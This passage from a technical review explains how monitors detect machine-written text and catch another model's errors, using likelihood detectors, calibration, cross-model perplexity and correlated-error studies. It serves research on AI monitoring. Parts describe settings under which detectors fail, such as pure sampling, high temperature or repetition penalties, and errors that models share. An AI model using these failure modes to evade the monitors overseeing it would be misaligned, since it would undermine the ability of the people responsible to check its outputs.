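The model that might have written the text is usually unknown, or its weights are unavailable. The monitor then has to score the text with a different model and rely on an assumption about how machine text differs from human text. The most common assumption, the likelihood hypothesis, is that the scorer assigns higher probability to machine text than to human text, because text generators choose likely tokens more often than people do.

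The simplest detector based on this hypothesis averages the log-probabilities and labels a text as machine-written if the average is high. This detector has the contextualization problem described earlier. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each try to correct for it by comparing the text's likelihood with the likelihood expected for that content.

DetectGPT compares the text with reworded versions of itself. If $x$ is the text and $\tilde{x}$ a rewording, the score is

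$$\log q(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log q(\tilde{x})\right]$$

A high score means that rewording the text usually makes it less probable, which DetectGPT treats as a sign of machine authorship. The method is slow because it has to produce and score the rewordings.

Fast-DetectGPT avoids rewording by using the other tokens that the scorer considered at each position:

$$\frac{\sum_i (H_i - s_i)}{\sigma}$$

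As before, $s_i$ is a token's surprisal and $H_i$ is the scorer's entropy at that position. The standard deviation of the token scores is $\sigma$. A high total means the text's surprisal was lower than its expected value under the scorer, so the detector labels the text as machine-written.

Binoculars uses two scorers, $q$ and $r$, which must share a tokenizer. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, give the score as

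$$B = \frac{\sum_i -\log q(w_i)}{\sum_i \sum_v -r(v)\log q(v)}$$

with all probabilities conditional on the preceding tokens. The numerator is the text's total surprisal under $q$. The denominator is the total surprisal that $q$ would give, on average, to tokens chosen by $r$ at the same positions. A low ratio counts as evidence of machine authorship.

All three detectors can do much worse when the scorer and the model that wrote the text come from different families. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) compared them on continuations of news articles, stories and encyclopedia passages, with GPT-2 Large as the default scorer. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.945 on text by GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the scorer's family, to 0.642 on text by Llama 3.2 3B. Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.979 to 0.743, and Binoculars' from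 0.992 to 0.684.

But the mismatch between scorer and author cannot be the whole explanation, because Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars still reached 0.980 and 0.964 on text from Llama 3 8B, which is also unrelated to GPT-2. The scores also depend on the author model's tendencies, including how the program that runs it picks tokens.

### How sampling settings create the signal

A program that generates text can change the model's probabilities before it picks a token. With a temperature $\tau$, it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

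$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and temperatures above 1 make them less likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Pure sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The three-letter language from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose the scorer from that example is also the author, and only the sampling setting changes:

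| Sampling setting | Resulting probabilities for A, B, C | Average surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.92 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.16 | 1.42 |

A low temperature or a small $k$ therefore makes the likelihood hypothesis more likely to hold. Without either, it can fail badly. In *DMAP*, Kempton and colleagues tested the three detectors on text generated by the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, using three datasets. With pure sampling, the AUROC was below 0.5 in all 27 combinations of detector, generating model and dataset. On stories by Qwen3, for example, the AUROC of Binoculars fell from 0.949 with top-k sampling at $k=50$ to 0.492 with pure sampling.

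This reversal has a theoretical explanation. A base model's full distribution is about as varied as the scorer's, but the two models differ in which unlikely tokens they give some probability. By the cross-entropy identity, this difference adds to the surprisal. Human writers, by contrast, largely avoid the least likely tokens. Kempton and colleagues found that people used the bottom 5% of OPT-125m's distribution much less than the model predicted, although this gap was smaller with more modern scorers.

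Researchers missed this partly because of a software default. Hugging Face's text generation library used to apply top-k sampling with $k=50$ unless the user turned it off. Kempton and colleagues found that the data behind most of the leading papers on these detectors, including the DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars papers, contained top-k text that was reported as purely sampled. Some of the published evidence for the likelihood hypothesis therefore reflected this default setting.

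Detection can fail even when the scorer is the model that wrote the text. Dubois and colleagues generated text from Llama 3.2 3B with 37 different sampling settings, then scored it with the same model and its instruction-tuned version. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.993 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.945 at 0.9, but only 0.020 at 1.1. It also fell to 0.071 under a mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared.

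Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for text that looks too surprising, could fix this near-perfect reversal for Binoculars. It would not fix Fast-DetectGPT, whose AUROC under the same repetition penalty was 0.444 because its scores for human and machine text overlapped. The more extreme settings have limited use for evading detection, since much of the text they produce is nonsense. At a temperature of 1.1, the machine text's perplexity was already 612, compared with 14 for the human text.

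Most people read text from assistants rather than base models, and assistants tend to favour likely tokens even when no sampling setting pushes them towards those tokens. Instruction tuning often makes models overconfident, putting too much probability on their preferred answers, and Kempton and colleagues suggest that this is why the likelihood hypothesis holds for assistants. They tested one possible cause of the overconfidence by fine-tuning small Pythia base models on answers from people, from Llama at a temperature of 1, or from Llama at 0.7. They then sampled from the fine-tuned models without adjusting the models' probabilities. Only the models trained on the low-temperature answers favoured tokens that were likely under OPT-125m. A sampling setting used to produce training data can therefore affect the weights of a model trained on that data, though this does not establish how commercial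 assistants became overconfident.

The likelihood hypothesis worked fairly well on older assistants. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, scored answers from ChatGPT and Mistral 7B Instruct with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. Treating low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship gave an AUROC of about 0.91. The Mistral answers had two sources of predictability, instruction tuning and top-p sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

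Another method, *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025), tests for the distortion that temperature and top-k sampling introduce when they rescale a model's probabilities, so it does not depend on which model wrote the text. It presumably cannot detect text sampled from a model's unmodified probabilities.

### Why averaging hides the remaining signal

If assistants are detectable because they are overconfident, detection should get harder as developers correct this. In *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) found that detection did get harder. They used OPT-125m to score the first 200 tokens of texts by three generations of OpenAI models, along with human texts of the same kinds.

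| Author | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT, recall at a 1% false positive rate | Average log-surprisal, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 65.7% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 16.0% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 8.4% | 0.56 |

The researchers attribute the decline to reduced overconfidence, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. The GPT-5.4 texts came from a newer dataset with different sampling settings, and the researchers warn that comparisons between their datasets need care. The decline also varies by developer. Fast-DetectGPT still reached 0.73 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.80 on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

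Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues found that much of the signal in text from newer models is still there, but averaging over tokens hides it. The scorer's final hidden layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, which is a point in "hidden space". Nearby points tend to represent similar contexts. The researchers divided this space into 50 regions and compared the log-probabilities of human and GPT-5.4 tokens in each. Overall, GPT-5.4's tokens were slightly more probable, with an average log-probability of −3.05 against −3.22 for people. In the largest region the gap was much wider, at −1.18 against −1.78. In some other regions human tokens were more probable, and the differences between regions were larger than the overall difference between GPT-5.4 and people.

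An average over the whole text mixes together how predictable the author's choices are and how often the text enters unpredictable contexts. Suppose there are only two kinds of context:

| | Surprisal in predictable contexts | Surprisal in open-ended contexts | Share of open-ended contexts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.0 bits | 6.0 bits | 50% | 4.5 bits |
| Machine | 2.5 bits | 5.5 bits | 70% | 4.6 bits |

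The machine's text is more predictable than the person's in both kinds of context, but it is more surprising overall because more of it is open-ended. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any case where combining different contexts weakens the signal.

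Their remedy, local calibration, judges each token against what a person and a machine would typically produce in that context. The calibrated score of a text is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log\frac{P\big(g(x_i) \mid Z(x_i), H\big)}{P\big(g(x_i) \mid Z(x_i), M\big)}$$

where $x_i$ is a token together with the tokens before it, and $g(x_i)$ is any token-level score, such as surprisal. $H$ and $M$ are the hypotheses that a person or a particular model wrote the text. $Z(x_i)$ describes the context with 30 numbers: 25 summarise its position in hidden space, and the other five are the scorer's highest next-token probabilities.

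Small neural networks trained on labelled human and machine text estimate the probabilities in this formula. For a given context, one network predicts the average and spread of human scores, and another predicts the same for the machine. A surprisal of 4 bits can therefore be evidence for either a person or the machine, depending on the context. Suppose the spreads are equal in the example above. In the predictable context, 4 bits suggests a person, because it is closer to the human average of 3 than to the machine average of 2.5. In the open-ended context, it suggests the machine, because it is closer to the machine average of 5.5 than to the human average of 6.

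The formula comes from the likelihood ratio for all the scores and contexts in a text. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues simplify this ratio by treating tokens as independent once their contexts are known, which they concede is not quite true. They also leave out a term for how often each context occurs in human and machine text. That term could help detection, but they wanted to measure only the effect of calibrating the scores.

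On GPT-5.4 text, local calibration raised the AUROC of average log-surprisal from 0.562 to 0.918, that of a token-level version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.628 to 0.854, and that of a detector based on DMAP from 0.689 to 0.939. Calibration improved all five detectors on all six sets of text by newer models. It did not always help on older text. For example, it lowered the AUROC of the token-level Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-3.5 text from 0.967 to 0.949.

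The results are weaker at a threshold a monitor might use. At a 1% false positive rate, calibrated log-surprisal detected 33% of GPT-5.4 texts and calibrated DMAP detected 55%. Without calibration, they detected about 6% and 7%, respectively.

The method achieved these gains with a small scorer, OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer. Binoculars used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models and reached only 0.692 on the same GPT-5.4 text. The main drawback of the OPT-125m method is that it needs labelled human text and labelled samples from each model it is meant to detect. The paper gives the training set size as about 2,000 texts per author in one place and 500 in another.

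People monitoring text often won't know in advance which model they need to detect. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues therefore pooled text from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude and trained a single calibrated DMAP detector to separate it from human text. The detector had an AUROC of 0.904 and caught 22.5% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. DALD, which fine-tunes the scorer on the same training text, did better, with an AUROC of 0.924 and a detection rate of 45.7%. But the training data included all three generators, so this experiment does not show how the detector would perform on a new model. Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues acknowledge that users have to choose the target models before training.

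Calibrated DMAP was tested on unfamiliar subject matter by leaving one of eight domains, such as recipes or poetry, out of the training data. For GPT-5.4, its AUROC fell from 0.946 on the training domains to 0.840 on the missing one. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 47% to 17%, with large differences between domains.

### False positives on human text

Changing the subject matter can be worse for human writers than these figures suggest. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to classify text as human or machine. This detector does not use likelihoods, but its input can change in the same ways. They trained it on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE dataset, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain.

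The detector's average AUROC on the unseen domains was high, at 0.934, but it gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 would therefore have wrongly flagged most of the human texts.

Both results can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every human text in a new domain scored 0.96 and every machine text scored 0.99, the AUROC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.95 would flag all the human texts as well as the machine ones. The operator could use labelled examples from the new domain to choose a better threshold. Even with the threshold set separately for each unseen domain to give a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% when it had trained on all the domains.

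The gap can be even wider when both the domain and the generators change. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on one benchmark, MIRAGE, and tested it on another, FAID. Its AUROC was 0.920, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 4.2%. Adding training data from several benchmarks helped but did not close the gap. On MAGE, adapting the detector with ten human-written and ten machine-written examples from the unseen domain raised average recall from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69.0%.

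A classifier can lose accuracy when the same kind of text comes from a different source. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on text from a mixture of sampling settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on every setting they tried. When they replaced the human test articles, which came from BBC News, with news articles from other outlets, average accuracy dropped to 72%. They changed only the human articles, so the extra errors were presumably human articles that the classifier labelled as machine-written.

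Detectors may be especially likely to mistake second-language writing for machine text. Learners often rely on common words and familiar constructions, which are easy for a scoring model to predict, and detectors based on the likelihood hypothesis classify predictable text as machine-written. There is some evidence that detectors are less accurate on learners' essays. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to label student theses and paper abstracts as human, machine or mixed. It was 93.7% accurate on text of the same kinds but 72.7% on essays from IELTS, an English exam taken mainly by non-native speakers. Further training on labelled IELTS essays raised its accuracy to 91.5%.

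These figures do not include how many of the errors were false accusations. Exam essays also differ from theses in ways unrelated to the writer's first language. Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall tested TempTest directly for bias against non-native speakers and report that it did at least about as well as other leading detectors, which is reassuring only if those detectors are fair.

Famous texts also cause false positives when the scorer has memorised them, as Llama had memorised *Alice in Wonderland*. Chen and Khisti warn that their detector may likewise rate human text as more machine-like if it was in the scorer's pretraining data.

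### Using the order of surprisals

Chen and Khisti's detector, SurpMark, is designed for cases where the monitor cannot score a text with the model that may have written it. It measures how surprisal changes from one token to the next. In their data, language models were more likely than people to follow a very surprising token with a predictable one.

An average cannot capture this pattern. If L is a token with low surprisal and H is one with high surprisal, the sequences LHLHLHLH and LLLLHHHH have the same average, but every H before the last is followed by an L in the first sequence and by another H in the second.

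SurpMark sorts surprisals into a small number of levels, usually six or seven, using a standard clustering method. It then counts how often each level follows each other level, which gives a table of transition probabilities. It builds one table for the text, $M_T$, one for a collection of machine text, $M_P$, and one for a collection of human text, $M_Q$. The score is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{GJS}(M_P, M_T, \alpha) - \mathrm{GJS}(M_Q, M_T, \alpha)$$

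GJS is the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from a weighted mixture of the two:

$$\mathrm{GJS}(A,B,\alpha)=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,C)+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,C), \qquad C=\frac{\alpha A+B}{1+\alpha}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the length of the reference collection divided by the length of the text. A low $\Delta$ means the text's transitions are closer to those of the machine collection. Chen and Khisti prove that if each level depends only on the one before it, $\Delta$ is a log-likelihood ratio. It compares the hypothesis that the text shares a source with the machine collection to the hypothesis that it shares one with the human collection.

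With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, SurpMark did well on text from newer closed models. Its average AUROC on GPT-5-Chat was 0.813 with seven levels, compared with 0.434 for Fast-DetectGPT. Averaged over Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark scored 0.783 and the best of the 13 other detectors scored 0.696. SurpMark's performance rose quickly until passages were about 150 to 200 tokens long, so it needs a reasonable amount of text.

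In these tests, though, the author was not really unknown, because for each author, Chen and Khisti had the same model write the 300 machine texts in the reference collection. SurpMark needed samples of the author's writing but not the author's probabilities.

They also tested SurpMark on a mix of text from Llama 2 70B, Claude Instant, GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2, which is closer to what a monitor would face. Its AUROC was 0.867 on scientific writing, 0.813 on stories and 0.902 on reviews. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught between 50% and 63% of machine texts. Taking the references from a different domain changed the AUROC only slightly in most cases, with the largest drop on stories, from 0.813 to 0.765. The references still came from the same benchmark and its set of generators, so these experiments don't test SurpMark on text from a model absent from its references.

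## Finding another model's wrong answers

After a monitor identifies which model wrote an answer, it still has to determine whether the answer is right. One obvious signal is the entropy of that model's own probabilities. A model without a good answer often spreads its probability over several candidates, so high entropy can indicate an error. But a model can also put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, and the resulting low entropy gives no sign of the error.

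In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) produced such confident errors on purpose. They added a short, harmless introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, to quiz questions that a model reliably answered correctly, and the model then got some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the confidence threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. In one test, about a fifth of Mistral 7B's wrong answers began with a token whose probability was at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth began with a token whose probability was at least 0.9. Because the prompts were meant to cause errors, these rates do not show how common confident errors are in ordinary use.

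When a model makes the same mistake every time, a second model that does not share the mistake can expose it, but sampling more answers from the first model does not.

### Scoring the answer with a second model

Gorbett and Jana, whose triage proposal opened the discussion of monitoring, define two scores. Write $x$ for the question, $w_1 \dots w_T$ for the author's answer and $q$ for the scorer. Cross-model perplexity is the scorer's perplexity on the answer, given the question:

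$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log q(w_i \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right)$$

Cross-model entropy is the scorer's average entropy at the same positions:

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_v q(v \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\log q(v \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

In the paper's example about the Second World War, Llama-3-8B generates its answer, "1942", by greedy decoding. A program then runs Qwen2.5-7B once on the question and answer together, computes both scores from that pass, and flags the answer if the perplexity is above the operator's threshold.

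Suppose that the year is a single token, and compare three possible scorers:

| Scorer | Probability of 1941 | Probability of 1942 | Cross-model perplexity of "1942" | Cross-model entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the right answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Unsure among four years | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Makes the author's mistake | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.57 |

With a perplexity threshold of 3, the first two scorers flag the wrong answer and the third does not. The unsure scorer would also flag the right answer, "1941", because its perplexity is 4 too.

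For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy depends only on the question, so the entropy column would be the same whichever year the author had given. Entropy can therefore only identify questions on which the scorer is uncertain. It cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. In a longer answer, the author's earlier tokens also affect the scorer's entropy at later positions.

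### Results on small models

Gorbett and Jana tested these scores with seven instruction-tuned models from five families, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They formed 14 or 15 author–scorer pairs for each test and used up to 2,000 questions. The tests were:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which the models answered with a single token.
- TriviaQA, quiz questions with short answers, both with and without a passage to consult.
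- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems, which the models worked through step by step in up to 256 tokens.

The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers, over all pairs:

| Test | Author's entropy | Author's perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
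| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity was clearly useful on MMLU, where it beat the answering model's entropy on 12 of 15 pairs. When Llama-3-8B scored answers by OLMo-3 7B, its average perplexity was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right. OLMo's entropy was nearly the same in both cases. On TriviaQA, the second model added little on average, and when no passage was provided, the answering model's entropy was the best of the four scores. On GSM8K, none of the four scores worked well.

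A good pair of models can do much better than the average pair. Gorbett and Jana sorted Qwen2.5-0.5B's MMLU answers by their perplexity under Qwen2.5-7B and divided them into fifths. Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the lowest and highest fifths, compared with 23 points when they sorted the answers by its own entropy.

Gorbett and Jana also tried sending the most suspicious questions to the scorer to answer. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this recovered, averaged over every possible number of questions sent. Choosing questions by cross-model perplexity recovered 0.803 of the gap on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K, compared with 0.546 and 0.583 for the author model's entropy. Gorbett and Jana say random choice would score 0, but their formula gives 0.5, since sending a random half of the questions recovers half the gap. Perplexity's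 score on GSM8K is thus only modestly better than chance.

### Scoring, asking or answering

A likelihood is an implicit sign of correctness, because the scorer is not asked to assess anything. An explicit method shows the scorer the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of "Yes". This also takes one forward pass. A third method has the scorer answer the question itself and checks whether its answer matches the proposed one. Semantic entropy samples several answers from the model that wrote the original answer (ten in this experiment), groups them by meaning, and measures how evenly they spread over the groups, so it needs no second model to answer the question.

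Gorbett and Jana compared these methods on pairs where the scorer was more than five percentage points more accurate than the author:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
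| Scorer's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Asking the scoring models directly whether an answer was correct gave results close to chance on MMLU and TriviaQA. On GSM8K, this method reached 0.603 in this experiment but only 0.463 in a separate experiment on eight pairs. The same models' likelihoods were much more informative on MMLU, so a scorer's probabilities can contain evidence of an error that is missing from its yes-or-no reply.

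The failure may be specific to small models that have to reply at once. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and had them write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They measured the gain from checking, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the answering model's overall accuracy. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and 75% of those that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A filled-in Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

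The main argument for cross-model perplexity is that it takes little computation, but how much it saves depends on the length of the answer. On MMLU, the scorer can produce its own one-token answer in a single forward pass. Comparing that answer with the other model's takes about as much computation as scoring and works slightly better. On GSM8K, writing a new solution can take up to 256 sequential steps. Scoring saves the most computation there, but it also detects errors least well, with an AUROC of 0.623 against 0.898 for comparing answers.

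With more computation, a monitor can compare several answers from several models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample $n$ answers $a_1 \dots a_n$ from the author and $n$ answers $b^{(i)}_1 \dots b^{(i)}_n$ from each of $m$ other models. With $s$ as the similarity in meaning between two answers, they compute

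$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k} s(a_j, a_k), \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{mn^2}\sum_{i,j,k} s\big(a_j, b^{(i)}_k\big)$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) measures how much the author's answers differ from one another. Total uncertainty (TU) measures how much the author's answers differ from the other models' answers. Epistemic uncertainty, EU = TU − AU, is the disagreement that variation in the author's answers does not account for. If the author answers "1942" every time and the other models answer "1941", AU is zero, but TU is above zero and can still reveal the error.

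Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, with up to ten samples per question for each score. Across all tasks combined, TU had an AUROC of 0.746 and AU had 0.707. The largest average gain on a single task was 0.15, on questions that require facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, TU raised the AUROC for GPT-4o's answers from 0.59 to 0.70 and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.58.

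The method works best when a question has one right answer that different models express in similar words. A news article can have many good summaries, so models can summarise it differently without any being wrong. On summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, EU alone had an AUROC of 0.37.

### How the likelihood score fails

The worst pair in Gorbett and Jana's tests was Mistral 7B writing the answers and Qwen2.5-7B scoring them, on TriviaQA with a passage. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 65%. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.421, so it tended to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. Gorbett and Jana explain that the models had similar gaps in their knowledge, so Qwen did not assign low probability to Mistral's errors.

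That is probably only part of the explanation. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an AUROC of 0.301, far below that of its entropy. Under greedy decoding, a token's surprisal cannot exceed the entropy at its position, so the two measures usually rise and fall together. The wording, tokenization or scoring of these answers may therefore have contributed. OLMo's answers to the same questions showed a similar pattern. Qwen was 13 percentage points more accurate than OLMo, but its perplexity on OLMo's answers had an AUROC of only 0.466.

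A right answer can have a high cross-model perplexity because of its wording, even when the scorer gives nearly all its probability to the right meaning. If a question asks which president was shot in Dallas, the scorer might give most of its probability to "John" as the first token. "JFK" is also right, but its first token would then have a high surprisal, because the scorer's probability for the right answer is divided among all the ways of writing it. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording, since it does not use the probability of the token that the author chose. On the OLMo answers for which perplexity worked poorly, Qwen's entropy had an AUROC of 0.843.

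Long reasoning poses a different problem, because averaging over 200 tokens can hide one wrong number. If this were the main problem on GSM8K, scoring only the digits of the final answer should help, but when Gorbett and Jana tried this on eight model pairs, the mean AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.618. With Qwen2.5-7B as the scorer, it rose from 0.668 to 0.755 for Llama 1B's answers but fell from 0.629 to 0.456 for Qwen2.5-0.5B's.

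A likely reason is that the scorer reads the author's working before it reaches the final number. If the author has written "12 × 4 = 46", then a final answer of 46 is the predictable continuation, even for a scorer that would have calculated 48. A scorer that solves the problem from the beginning does so without the faulty step in its context. This would explain why comparing answers did so much better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.985 for the Llama 1B answers.

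Cross-model perplexity also failed on GSM8K answers by Gemma-3 270M, the smallest model that wrote answers, with AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.530. Gemma got only 5% of the problems right, which Gorbett and Jana suggest was too few to provide a contrast. But comparing Gemma's answers with Qwen2.5-7B's detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.956.

### Mistakes that models share

All these methods need a second model that makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

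Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Whatever the cause, a monitor will miss an error if the scorer gives the author's wrong answer a high likelihood. Suppose an author gets 100 questions wrong, and the scorer gives a wrong answer the highest likelihood on 50 of them. If the two models have the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, the scorer rates the author's answer most likely in 30 of the 100 errors. A threshold that flagged these 30 would probably flag many right answers too, so a monitor with few false alarms could catch about 70 errors at most.

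Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for these factors. Models sold under different brands may still be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

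Overlap in errors is tricky to compare across models, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that two models pick the same option if each one samples from its own probabilities. It is the sum over options of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement is

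$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the models' average probabilities for the right option, and the last factor is an average over questions with $k$ options each. If two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 would then give a CAPA of 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

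Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty alone does not explain the increase. This is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, and its cause is unclear. If the pattern continues as models improve, it will become harder to catch a model's remaining errors with a comparable model from another company.

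Later studies found that models also share errors in forecasting and programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in their errors, though some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

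Adding more models to a vote therefore helps less than it seems to. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model and 0.396 between different models. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2.

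A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one.

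### A different scorer or a stronger one

An operator may have to choose between a scorer that is more accurate than the model that wrote the answer and one from a different family. Gorbett and Jana argue that on questions like MMLU's, the scorer only needs to differ from the writing model in architecture and training. Across their MMLU pairs, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much more accurate the scorer was. The highest AUROC, 0.896, came from pairing OLMo and Qwen, which are similar in size but from different families.

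Their two same-family pairs weaken this argument. Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.841 on answers by Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Llama-3-8B reached 0.817 on answers by Llama 1B, while the 13 pairs from different families averaged 0.711. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than Llama-3-8B on Llama 1B's answers, at 0.786, even though it came from a different family than Llama 1B and was more accurate on MMLU (72% versus 62%). The MMLU results therefore give little support to choosing a scorer by accuracy alone, but they don't show that a different family is necessary. Two pairs are too few to settle the matter, especially since the scorer in each was much larger than the model that wrote the answers.

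A stronger scorer helped on TriviaQA. The accuracy gap between scorer and author had a correlation of 0.63 with the AUROC, and pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A scorer of the same size as the author may lack the same facts. Cross-model perplexity reached its highest AUROC in any test, 0.938, when Llama-3-8B scored TriviaQA answers by Llama 1B, a weaker model from the same family. On GSM8K there was no clear relationship between the accuracy gap and the AUROC.

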